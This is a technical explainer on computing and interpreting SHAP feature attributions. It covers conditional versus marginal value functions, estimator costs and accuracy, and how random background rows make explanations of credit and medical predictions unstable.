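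The second example uses loans from Lending Club. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by attribution, set up to ten of them to their averages one at a time, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. For this type of model, setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly its marginal attribution, so the marginal ranking was bound to produce the larger drop. The result still confirms that conditional attributions poorly predict what happens when we change one input and leave the rest alone.

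In the third example, the researchers looked for genes that affect a drug response. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a response equal to the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional attribution found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal attribution, because a gene that the model had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene that it had kept.

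Marginal attributions for an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, found about as many of the true genes as the conditional attributions had. Estimating the conditional values had taken six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. So even for a question about the data, it can be better to change the model than the value function.

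### Estimating the conditional values

A conditional value function takes a long time to compute, and it also requires the distribution of the absent features given every coalition of known ones. With ten features there are 1,024 coalitions, and we rarely know any of these distributions.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the obvious method, averaging the predictions for all training cases that match the input on the known features, can fail when the features are continuous. Often only the input itself matches, so v equals f(x) as soon as any feature is known, and the first feature in the order gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this.

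They tried counting near matches as well, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations on each known feature. This made the attributions less sensitive to noise, but they changed with the width, and there was no clear way to choose it. Aas and colleagues give nearby cases more weight or assume a distribution such as the normal one, and Frye and colleagues use a neural network to model the missing values. Each of these adds assumptions, and an error in the estimated distribution becomes an error in the attributions. (The stored counts in path-dependent TreeSHAP are another rough estimate.)

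### How far the two versions diverge

In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) compute both versions for a case where the distribution is known, so estimation error plays almost no part. The model is

f(x) = −2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3

and the input is (1, 1, 1). All three features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation is 0.9 between the first two, 0.75 between the last two, and 0.5 between the first and third.

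| Measure | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal attribution | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Conditional attribution | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |

The prediction and the average are both 0, so each row should add up to 0 apart from rounding. The attribution of x_2 falls from 1.50 to almost 0. If we learn only that x_2 is 1, we expect x_1 to be 0.9 and x_3 to be 0.75. The expected output is then −1.8 + 1.5 + 0.375 = 0.075, because the expected contribution of x_1 cancels nearly all of what x_2 and x_3 contribute. The feature x_3 has the smallest weight in the model but the largest conditional attribution.

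These correlations are strong, and the weights have opposite signs, which makes the cancellation worse. With weaker correlations the two versions would be closer. But the example shows that the two versions can also disagree on features the model uses, since it uses all three here.

### What the slope avoids and what it gives up

For the same function, the slopes are −2, 1.5 and 0.5 regardless of how the features are correlated. Computing them requires no composite inputs and no estimate of how the features are distributed, because the slope depends only on the model's outputs at the input and right next to it.

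The slope at a single point can also depend on impossible inputs. The slope for x_1 is the effect of changing x_1 while x_2 stays fixed, and if the two features are always equal, even the smallest such change produces an input that can't occur. A model that returns x_1 and one that returns x_2 give the same output for every borrower, but their slopes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and we can't determine from the data alone which is right. Still, a tiny step away from the data is usually less risky than SHAP's composite of two different people.

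The slope is simple, but it doesn't compare the input with other inputs, so it is (1, 0) whether or not the borrower owns a home. It also leaves out any information that one feature carries about another. Chen and colleagues note that biologists often look for important genes by reading the weights of a linear model, which are its slopes. If the model dropped a gene because it already used a correlated one, that gene's slope is 0 and the biologist may overlook it.

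### Attempts at a middle course

Several methods keep only some of the relations between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, presents one in which setting a feature changes only the features it influences. Owning a home makes someone liable for property tax, but not the reverse, so setting x_2 doesn't change x_1, and the attributions are 0.5 and 0, as in the marginal version. If x_2 caused x_1 instead, they would be 0.25 and 0.25. The method also gives the same attributions as the marginal version when two features are related only through a common cause, and the same as the conditional version when each influences the other. But the analyst has to know the causal structure to use it.

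Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, regards the marginal, conditional and causal versions as correct answers to different questions. He considers it usually appropriate to vary the features independently when explaining the software itself, but an explanation of the wider system, where changing one thing affects others, has to include those effects. His method lets the person asking specify the outcome to compare with and the features to hold fixed, then computes Shapley values using only references that meet those conditions.

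*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, August 2026), the most recent proposal, keeps relations that are exact and known and does not estimate the others. In its example, a lender's database has one column for age and another for life stage (young, middle or older), and each age belongs to only one life stage. A 35-year-old applicant was refused a loan. KernelSHAP, a widely used way of computing marginal values, combines her age with the life stage of a 63-year-old and runs the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

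RelShap prevents this in four steps:

1. It collects exact relations from the database's rules, from the query that produced the table, and from the table itself.
2. The analyst checks these relations and decides which to enforce.
3. For each coalition, it fills in every absent feature whose value follows from the known ones. An age of 35 makes the life stage "middle".
4. It fills in the remaining features from the background as usual.

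With RelShap, some coalitions lead to the same composite inputs, so it can reuse the results and save time. In the example, KernelSHAP gave life stage the largest attribution, 0.23, while RelShap gave it 0 and ranked age first. Lee and colleagues computed both explanations over all coalitions and references, so sampling error can't account for the change. They note that the attribution won't always drop to exactly 0.

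RelShap doesn't settle the dispute over unused features. In the homeowner example, each feature determines the other, so RelShap gives each 0.25, as the conditional version does. If the correlation is 0.8, there is no exact relation to enforce, so RelShap gives the marginal result.

Details of the method can also change the attributions a lot. Lee and colleagues give an example where x_1 is a whole number from 1 to 8 and x_2 is half of x_1, rounded up. For the function x_1 + x_2 and the input (8, 4), the marginal attributions are 3.5 for x_1 and 1.5 for x_2, while they calculate RelShap attributions of 4.25 and 0.75. But when only x_2 = 4 is known, their calculation still draws x_1 from all eight numbers, although only 7 and 8 are possible. Their general definition seems to rule out the other six, which would make the attributions 2.75 and 2.25.

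They tested the method on a model that looks only at whether age is above 50, except that it adds an extra amount for impossible combinations of age and life stage. These are the shares of coalitions that produced an impossible combination:

| Method | Impossible combinations |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 31.8% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| ManifoldShap | 5.1% |
| RelShap | 0% |

ManifoldShap, by Taufiq and colleagues, estimates the region where real data lie and excludes composites outside it. RelShap always ranked age above life stage, while the other methods sometimes reversed that order. The test shows that estimated distributions include some impossible inputs, even with only two features. It also favoured RelShap, because the researchers designed the model to behave abnormally on exactly the inputs that RelShap excludes.

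Impossible inputs were common in more realistic data too. Across groups of the nine datasets, an average of 64% to 74% of coalitions violated at least one relation between columns. Some of these relations may be coincidences, though. In a small table, a pair of columns can determine a third just because few rows share the same values, and RelShap would enforce that relation unless the analyst noticed.

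An optional setting also traces each row back to the original database. If the applicant is the only 35-year-old there, her age also determines her employment and her total transactions, so age gets credit for all of them. Sundararajan and Najmi found this problem with exact matches. If all her values were unique, all her features would get equal attributions. Lee and colleagues leave the question of whether people prefer RelShap's explanations to a future study. A later section describes a trial in which fraud analysts used conditional explanations.

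## The cost of explaining 9,000 credit predictions

Marginal attributions don't require estimating how the features are distributed, but they can still take a lot of computation. For example, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* uses the Give Me Some Credit dataset, which has 45,000 borrowers with 10 features each. The researchers explained a model's predictions for 9,000 of them, with a background of 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions.

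Ten features have exactly 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions, so this was all of them. Finding v for one coalition takes 100 runs of the model, one for each background row. The total is

9,000 borrowers × 1,024 coalitions × 100 rows = 921,600,000 model runs

The job took about 24 hours on one Nvidia L40S, a data-centre graphics processor. That is about 10,700 runs per second, or 9.6 seconds per borrower. We could have skipped about 0.2% of the runs, because the full coalition needs only one run per borrower and the empty coalition has the same value for every borrower.

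The slopes need one forward and one backward pass per borrower. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, computing the slopes for all 9,000 borrowers would take about two and a half seconds at the same speed. Unlike the slopes, expected gradients compare each borrower with the background. They would take about 42 minutes with 1,000 draws per borrower. For decision trees, TreeSHAP is the obvious choice.

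With 50 features, the slopes still take one forward and one backward pass per borrower, but the number of coalitions grows to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At the same speed, evaluating them all for a single borrower would take more than 330,000 years. If we keep to 1,024 coalitions per borrower, the job takes 24 hours, but we evaluate only about one coalition in a trillion.

### When exact values are out of reach

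TreeSHAP uses the structure of the model to avoid listing the coalitions. Researchers in computational complexity have studied which other models allow this. They call a problem tractable if the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No method this fast is known for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues showed in 2022 that conditional Shapley values can be NP-hard even for a single decision tree. Their proof used a naive Bayes distribution, in which the features are independent within each class. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended the analysis to marginal values and single baselines:

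| Model | Single baseline or marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, one tree, or a sum of trees | Tractable | Tractable for independent features, hard for a background of data rows |
| Trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

An XGBoost classifier's log-odds are a sum of trees, so they belong in the first row. Computing Shapley values for the final yes/no decision belongs in the second row. For neural networks, the problem is hard even with a single baseline, the simplest version of SHAP.

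These results concern computing exact values in the worst case, as the number of features grows. They don't imply that the calculation is difficult for 10 features, or rule out good estimates. With 50 features, changing v by 1 for a single coalition of 25 features changes the attribution of each member by only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. An exact method has to account for this change, even though it is too small for anyone reading the explanation to notice.

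The amount of computation needed for the causal Shapley values from the previous section depends on the causal graph. If one feature blocks every path from another feature to the outcome, then once the first is set, setting the second makes no difference, so the coalitions with and without the second have the same value. Witter and colleagues use this to compute exact Shapley values, but with d features there can be anywhere from d to 2^d distinct coalition values.

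### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, works for any model. It tries to predict v(S) by adding up one number for each known feature:

v(S) ≈ φ_0 + the sum of φ_i over the features i in S

The method has four steps:

1. Choose some coalitions. If the budget covers all of them, KernelSHAP simply lists them, as the *RelShap* paper explains, and otherwise it draws them at random.
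2. Compute v for each coalition by running the model on every background row.
3. Give each coalition a weight that depends on s, the number of known features.
4. Find the numbers φ_i that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors. These are the attributions.

The weight, where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions with s features, is

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

For the 10 features of the credit data, the weights are:

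| Known features | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 0.1000 | 39% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 17% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7% |

The smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight because they isolate one feature's effect, either when it is the only feature present or when it is the only one of the ten missing.

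When zero or all ten features are known, the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. The regression must therefore match v exactly in both cases, so φ_0 must equal the average background prediction, and the attributions must add up to the prediction minus that average. This means KernelSHAP satisfies completeness even when the individual attributions are wrong.

We can try this on the hiring model from the first section, where v is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.5 if only "male" is known, 0.9 if only "good lifter" is known and 1 with both. The constraints set φ_0 to 0.5 and make the two attributions add up to 0.5. Both one-feature coalitions have the same weight, so we minimise

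(0 − φ_male)² + (0.4 − φ_lifter)²

The solution is 0.05 and 0.45, the exact Shapley values. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that this regression gives the exact Shapley values for any value function if it includes all the coalitions.

SHAP values computed from a random sample of coalitions are only estimates. KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their weights, then counts each draw equally to avoid applying the weights twice. If our sample from the hiring model contained only the coalition "male", the estimates would be 0 and 0.5. These are wrong but have the correct sum, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal the error.

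### Random orders and their reverses

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values from their definition. We draw a random order of the features, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes v. We repeat this with new orders and average the changes for each feature. One order of 10 features passes through nine coalitions between the empty and the full one and gives one such change for each feature.

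The estimates have no systematic error, however few orders we use. To bound the random error, *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026), which uses the method to divide payoffs in an economic game, applies a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. If no feature ever changes v by more than R, the probability that an attribution is off by δ or more after K orders is at most

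2 exp(−Kδ² / 2R²)

For a predicted probability, R is 1. To be 95% sure that one attribution is within 0.05 of the truth, we need about 2,950 orders, regardless of the number of features. With 10 features, these orders pass through about 26,600 coalitions, so it is quicker to evaluate all 1,024 possible coalitions once. With 50 features, they pass through about 145,000, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁵ possible.

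Typical errors are smaller than the inequality's worst-case bound. Evaluating 1,024 coalitions covers about 20 orders of 50 features. If the amount a feature adds has a standard deviation of 0.1 across orders, the typical error is about 0.02. Halving that error takes four times as many orders.

We can reduce the error of both methods by evaluating each coalition along with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In permutation sampling, we do this by using each order and its reverse. Suppose two features add 1 to the prediction only when both are known. In any order, the later one gets the whole 1, but averaging an order with its reverse gives each the correct 1/2. With three features that add 1 only when all are known, this average gives 1/2, 0 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each, so we need more orders.

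For a long time, researchers knew that this "paired sampling" worked better than they could explain. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a general reason. We can split any value function into an odd part, half the difference between v(S) and v of the complement, and an even part, half their sum. These are the two parts for the hiring model:

| Known | v | Odd part | Even part |
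|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Male | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Good lifter | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the even part, "male" adds −0.05 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, which average to 0. The same is true of every feature in every value function, because whatever a feature adds to the even part in one order, it subtracts in the reverse order. The Shapley values therefore depend only on the odd part. Here, "male" adds 0.05 to the odd part in either order, so the order adds no randomness. Evaluating complements together separates the two parts, so the even part no longer affects the estimate.

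If no interaction involves more than two features, pairing removes all the random error. The Shapley value is then the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes last. For 10 features, we could compute this from 20 coalitions, which would cut the 24-hour job to 28 minutes. But we rarely know in advance that a credit model has no larger interactions.

### Newer estimators

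Recent methods mostly keep KernelSHAP's approach of fitting a simple model to a sample of coalitions, but they change how they draw the sample or which model they fit.

LeverageSHAP, by Musco and Witter (2025), changes KernelSHAP's sampling by first picking the number of known features, with every number equally likely, and then picking a coalition of that size. For 10 features, 22% of the draws have one or nine known features, compared with 39% in KernelSHAP, so middle-sized coalitions are drawn more often. The name comes from leverage, a measure of how strongly a data point can influence a regression.

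Regression-adjusted sampling, or RegressionMSR, is another 2025 method that Witter worked on. It trains a set of decision trees to predict v from the list of known features. Exact Shapley values for trees are quick to compute, so the method starts from those and uses the sampled coalitions to estimate a correction for the trees' errors. If the trees predict v well, the correction is small and adds little random error. Without it, the estimates might never reach the right values, however many coalitions we evaluate.

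*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds interactions to KernelSHAP's regression. Each chosen group of features gets one extra number, which counts only when the whole group is known. The method then divides that number equally among the group's features. The hiring model becomes 0.5, plus 0.4 for a known lifter, plus 0.1 if both features are known. Each feature gets half of the 0.1, so the attributions are again 0.05 and 0.45.

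Adding all the pairs of features provably makes no difference if KernelSHAP already uses paired sampling, provided there are enough coalitions to fit them. The benefit begins with groups of three. Ten features have 120 such groups, but 50 features have 19,600. Each group adds a term to the regression, and the running time grows with the square of the number of terms.

OddSHAP, proposed by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, fits only the odd part. It trains decision trees on the sampled coalitions to find the most important interactions among an odd number of features, then runs the regression with those. By default, it allows one regression term for every ten coalitions. With 50 features and 1,024 sampled coalitions, the regression can include the 50 single features and 53 interactions.

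The comparison of the methods used 30 predictions from each of eight models, with about 100 coalitions per feature. The table shows mean squared errors in millionths for four of the models. An error of 100 millionths means a typical attribution is off by about 0.01.

| Method | Film reviews (14 features) | House prices (15) | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 5,300 | 110 | 3,500 |
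| LeverageSHAP | 77 | 340 | 32 | 620 |
| RegressionMSR | 31 | 13 | 300 | 240 |
| PolySHAP, groups of three | 80 | 0.32 | 40 | – |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 0.51 | 4.2 | 58 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight models, although another method beat it on two of the four shown here. RegressionMSR did worse than plain permutation sampling on the cancer data. The models in the table are all sets of trees, except the film-review model, which is a neural network. That gives an advantage to methods that use trees to approximate the value function, as *PolySHAP* points out about its own tests.

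The accuracy of one rival to OddSHAP, a fixed design by Zhou and colleagues, depends heavily on the type of model. The design assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. On the cancer data, its error was 0.64 millionths, far below OddSHAP's. On the film reviews, its error was 1,600 millionths, more than twice that of permutation sampling, because the neural network has such interactions.

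With 10,000 coalitions, using about 1,000 terms reduced OddSHAP's error to a sixth or less of LeverageSHAP's on every reported model. With too many terms, the regression started to fit the peculiarities of the sample and the error rose again. OddSHAP's own computing time grows with the cube of the budget unless the user limits the number of terms.

All the methods so far set their sampling scheme before evaluating any coalitions. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), the latest method, uses the values already computed to choose each new pair of coalitions. It fits a statistical model that predicts v for unevaluated coalitions, with an uncertainty for each prediction, then evaluates the pair that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. On average over 14 test cases, it matched OddSHAP's accuracy with as few as half the evaluations.

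Choosing coalitions takes time too. An earlier version of ShapleyOG needed 18 hours for one explanation with 101 features and 2,048 coalitions, while the current version takes less than a minute. Rundel and colleagues found that it beats the other methods at equal total time if evaluating one coalition takes at least 0.1 seconds. At 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP is faster. In the credit example, a coalition takes 100 model runs, or about 0.01 seconds, so choosing carefully wouldn't be worthwhile. Spending ten extra seconds per borrower would add 25 hours.

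(Witter is a co-author of LeverageSHAP, RegressionMSR, PolySHAP, OddSHAP and ShapleyOG, so most of these comparisons come from one circle of researchers. They do rank their own earlier methods below the newer ones.)

### How many coalitions are enough?

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that many of these estimators have the same kind of error. Each one relies, openly or implicitly, on a simple stand-in for v. The main part of the mean squared error is the variance of the stand-in's error, suitably weighted, divided by the number of coalitions sampled, so a better stand-in and a better way of sampling both reduce it. Their method, EASE, uses a first batch of coalitions to choose both, and it had lower errors than existing estimators in their tests.

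They also prove how many coalitions this formula needs to be reliable. For n features, the number grows in proportion to n times a power of log n. Even with a fourth power, going from 10 to 50 features multiplies the number needed by about 40, but multiplies the total number of coalitions by about a trillion.

This helps with large models, but it doesn't guarantee a small error. If v has strong interactions that the stand-in misses, the error can be large even when the formula for calculating that error is reliable.

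The guarantee for leverage sampling, which Fumagalli, Witter and Musco restate for their method, has a similar limitation. With somewhat more coalitions than terms in the regression, the fit is very probably almost as good as one that uses every coalition, but even that fit may be poor. An analyst can gauge the error for a particular prediction by repeating the estimate with new coalitions and seeing how much it changes.

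### Training a network to produce the attributions

The estimators start from scratch for every borrower. FastSHAP instead trains a second neural network, the explainer, that takes an input and returns all its attributions in one pass. Training it doesn't require the true Shapley values. At each step, we pick a random input, draw a coalition S with probability proportional to its KernelSHAP weight, and compute v(S). We then adjust the explainer so that the attributions of the features in S add up to something closer to v(S) − v(∅). The explainer thus learns to solve KernelSHAP's regression for all inputs at once. A final correction spreads any missing amount equally over the features, which ensures completeness.

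Training a FastSHAP explainer can take a lot of computation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to train one based on BERT, a language model. The explainer and the model under study both had to fit in the processor's memory, which left room for only one text at a time and 32 coalitions per text. The training was unstable, and even after an extensive search for better settings it took three days on one Nvidia A100.

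*OperatorSHAP* is a recent version for neural networks that solve physical equations, where the features are points on a grid. The table compares its errors with those of other methods. The errors are relative to the size of the attributions, so an explanation of all zeros would have an error of 1.

| Problem | Features | KernelSHAP | RegressionMSR | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
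| Burgers' equation | 64 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Flow around a cylinder | 64 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 9.20 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR had 1,024 model runs for 64 features and 2,048 for 1,024 features. With hardly two coalitions per feature, KernelSHAP's estimates in the last row are useless. OperatorSHAP's are far better, but still off by about half the size of the attributions. (The reference values were themselves estimates, from RegressionMSR with a much larger budget.)

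Integrated gradients took 50 steps and did best on Burgers' equation. When the researchers replaced the model's output with a yes/no decision, the slopes were zero everywhere, and so were the integrated gradients. OperatorSHAP then had an error of 0.16 on Burgers' equation with 64 features, compared with 0.54 for KernelSHAP.

Training an explainer reduced the total number of model runs only after between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method it replaced. The credit example has 9,000 borrowers. These figures come from physics, so they are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that a trained explainer suits a lender who explains every new application rather than an analyst with one batch. The lender would also have to train a new explainer whenever the credit model changed.

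A related approach trains a simplified copy of the model and computes exact Shapley values for the copy. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) reports that this was 25 to 1,000 times as fast as sampling on standard regression datasets, with comparable accuracy. The values are exact only for the copy, so any difference between the copy and the original becomes an error in the explanation.

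### The hundred background rows

Better sampling of coalitions reduces only one of the two multipliers. A coalition still takes 100 model runs if the background has 100 rows. The methods differ in which multiplier they reduce:

| Method | Coalitions | Background rows |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and the newer estimators | A sample | All rows for each coalition |
| Smaller background | No change | Fewer |
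| Single baseline | No change | One |
| TreeSHAP with an explicit background | No listing needed | All rows |
| TreeSHAP with stored counts | No listing needed | None |
| Expected gradients | None | A sample |
| Trained explainer | A sample, during training only | Needed during training only |

With one baseline row instead of 100, the 24-hour job would take about 14 minutes, but the attributions would be relative to the prediction at that row, not the average prediction over the background distribution. With ten random rows, the job would take 2.4 hours, and the attributions would depend more on which rows were drawn.

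Permutation sampling can also reduce the number of model runs. The attribution against a whole background is the average of the attributions against each reference in it, so we can draw a new reference for each random order instead of running every row. One order of 10 features then takes 10 model runs. The original job used 102,400 runs per borrower, enough for 10,240 orders, each with a reference drawn from the entire training set. If the amount a feature adds has a standard deviation of 0.2 between draws, the typical error in its attribution is about 0.002.

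This might well be a better use of the same 24 hours. Listing all 1,024 coalitions removes the error from sampling coalitions, but the attributions still depend on which 100 background rows the analyst drew.

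## A refused loan explained twice with different results

The random draw of background rows can change the reasons a refused applicant gets for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* opens with an example from German Credit, a standard dataset of about 1,000 loan applicants. A neural network gave applicant 187 a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and the researchers explained this prediction twice with KernelSHAP, using the same settings but new random draws. The two runs had none of their top three features in common. One gave the largest attributions to the amount of credit, the number of existing credits and the duration of the loan, and the other to savings, the state of the checking account and credit history.

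Five runs gave these results:

| Feature | Median attribution | Lowest to highest | Ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Amount of credit | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

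The first four features have similar medians and overlapping ranges, so it would be fair to call them about equally important. The variation for existing credits is a more serious problem, because their attribution was about 0.004 in three runs and 0.084 in another. A lender who saw only the run with 0.084 would call them a major reason for the refusal.

Applicant 187 is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the same data, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

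### Four datasets and five kinds of model

The researchers repeated the exercise on four datasets with single decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a simple neural network and FT-Transformer, a neural network that applies the architecture behind most language models to tables. Each explanation used 100 background rows, the number in many SHAP tutorials. Five seeds (numbers that determine the random draws) gave five explanations per person, and so ten pairs to compare. There were four main measures:

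- The distance between two whole sets of attributions, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- The Jaccard distance between the top threes, which is 1 minus the number of shared features divided by the number of different features in both lists together. Replacing one feature gives 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.
- Rank-biased overlap, which compares whole rankings but gives more weight to the top.
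- How often the leading feature differs.

The table shows the share of pairs that disagreed for FT-Transformer with KernelSHAP. The compressed background contains rows chosen to resemble the full data, using a method described below.

| Dataset | People | Features | Top three differ, random rows | Leading feature differs, random rows | Leading feature differs, compressed background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
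| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 32.0% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the five runs with random rows did not all rank the same feature first for 68% of borrowers. Explanations generally varied more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6 than when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9, but the reverse was true for several models on Give Me Some Credit, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

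### Small distances, different rankings

On Give Me Some Credit, using 100 random rows as the background instead of the full training data changed the attributions by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average, depending on the model. These explanations look stable by the first measure, but only about 7% of the borrowers ran into serious payment trouble, so most predicted probabilities are low and most attributions are small and close together.

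Suppose the two leading features have true attributions of 0.0200 and 0.0185, and each estimate has a typical error of 0.0025. If the errors are independent, a single run puts the wrong feature first about a third of the time, and two runs disagree about 45% of the time. Yet with errors of this size in all ten features, the distance between the two runs' attributions is only about 0.011.

A swap like this hardly matters to someone who sees the numbers, because the two features are almost equally important, but it matters a lot in a letter that states only the main reason for a refusal.

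The researchers compared the differences with simulated explanations to judge which were large. For the distances, they randomly divided a total of 0.4 among the features, giving most of it to about a third of them. For the rankings, they slightly shuffled a common ranking. They tried a range of settings and took the lowest average difference as the threshold. Hardly any distances exceeded it, but many ranking differences did.

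These thresholds are less informative than they seem. The paper's formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125 for ten features. If a borrower's absolute attributions add up to 0.06 in both runs, the distance can't exceed 0.12, even if the ranking is completely reversed. For the top three features, the German Credit threshold is 0.298, but replacing a single feature gives 0.5, so the percentages for the top three only measure how often any of them changed. The researchers also picked settings that roughly matched the variation they had observed. They describe the thresholds as reference points and say that exceeding one proves neither statistical significance nor harm.

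### Background rows or coalitions?

The study's seeds controlled which background rows KernelSHAP used, but not which coalitions it drew. Each run used at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions possible with German Credit's 16 features, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement about applicant 187 came from the rows and how much from the coalitions.

The caveat has little bearing on the result for Give Me Some Credit, where KernelSHAP used every coalition, so the disagreement must come from the background rows. The researchers' tests with the full training data as the background are consistent with this. In those tests, the disagreement almost disappeared for Diabetes, where KernelSHAP also used every coalition. For German Credit, the neural networks' top three features still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs, although every run used the same 790 background rows.

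With many features, the two kinds of randomness add up. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, the top three features differed in 78% to 84% of pairs. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem, because estimating them also involves random draws. For FT-Transformer on the Diabetes data, the leading feature differed in 5.2% of pairs with the conditional version and 7.1% with the marginal one.

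### Larger backgrounds

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, had already measured the effect of adding rows to the background. They trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, to predict which patients would die in hospital. They then drew 100 backgrounds of each size they tested and used DeepSHAP to explain the predictions for 13,476 admissions.

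| Background rows | Variance of age's attribution, all admissions | Order of neighbours | Same quarter of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.3 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

Dividing the variance by the number of admissions and taking the square root gives the typical variation for one patient. It was about 0.11 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000. The last two columns compare feature rankings over all patients, where 1 means perfect agreement. Features mostly stayed in the same quarter of the ranking, but their exact order kept changing even with 1,000 rows.

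The highest and lowest quarters were more stable than the middle. This may be partly because a feature in the middle can move out of its quarter in either direction, while one at the top can only move down.

Yuan and colleagues tested one dataset and one model, and recommend the largest practical background. The results for Give Me Some Credit support this. Using 1,600 random rows instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%. But the 24-hour job from the previous section would then take 16 days.

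The problem is easier to avoid with tree models, because TreeSHAP can use the full training data as the background, without random sampling. The study used KernelSHAP even on trees to treat all models alike.

### Choosing the rows more carefully

In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) improve a small background by choosing its rows well. Their method, "compress then explain", selects real rows with an algorithm called kernel thinning. We can judge a selection by comparing the average of a smooth function of the features over the selected rows with its average over all the data. The largest gap for any function in a broad class is the maximum mean discrepancy, which kernel thinning is designed to keep small. The value function v is also an average over the background, and Baniecki and colleagues prove that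 a small discrepancy limits the error in v for every coalition.

On Give Me Some Credit, compression reduced KernelSHAP's average error by 39%. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of random rows, so matching that improvement without compression would take about 2.7 times as many. This agrees with the general finding that compression needs a half to a third as many model runs for the same accuracy, which would cut the 24-hour job to between 8 and 12 hours. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 takes less than a second. Compression also reduced the error of expected gradients on CIFAR-10 by 21%.

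These gains are compatible with the 32.0% disagreement in the earlier table. In the example with attributions of 0.0200 and 0.0185, reducing the errors by 39% lowers the disagreement between two runs only from 45% to about 37%. The remaining errors are still large compared with the gap between the features. (A newer selection method, in *EMS Coreset* (2026), replaces the full training data with 64 rows. Its test records the largest error as well as the average, which is useful because a single large error can change a ranking.)

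Runs that use k-means cluster centres agree closely, but the centres, like Hentschel's neutral inputs, define a different background. Suppose a model outputs 1 (trouble) for anyone with more than five late payments and 0 for everyone else, and a cluster contains nine borrowers with no late payments and one with ten. The average prediction for the cluster is 0.1. The centre has one late payment, so its prediction is 0. A borrower with no late payments gets an attribution of −0.1 against the real rows, but 0 in every run against the centre.

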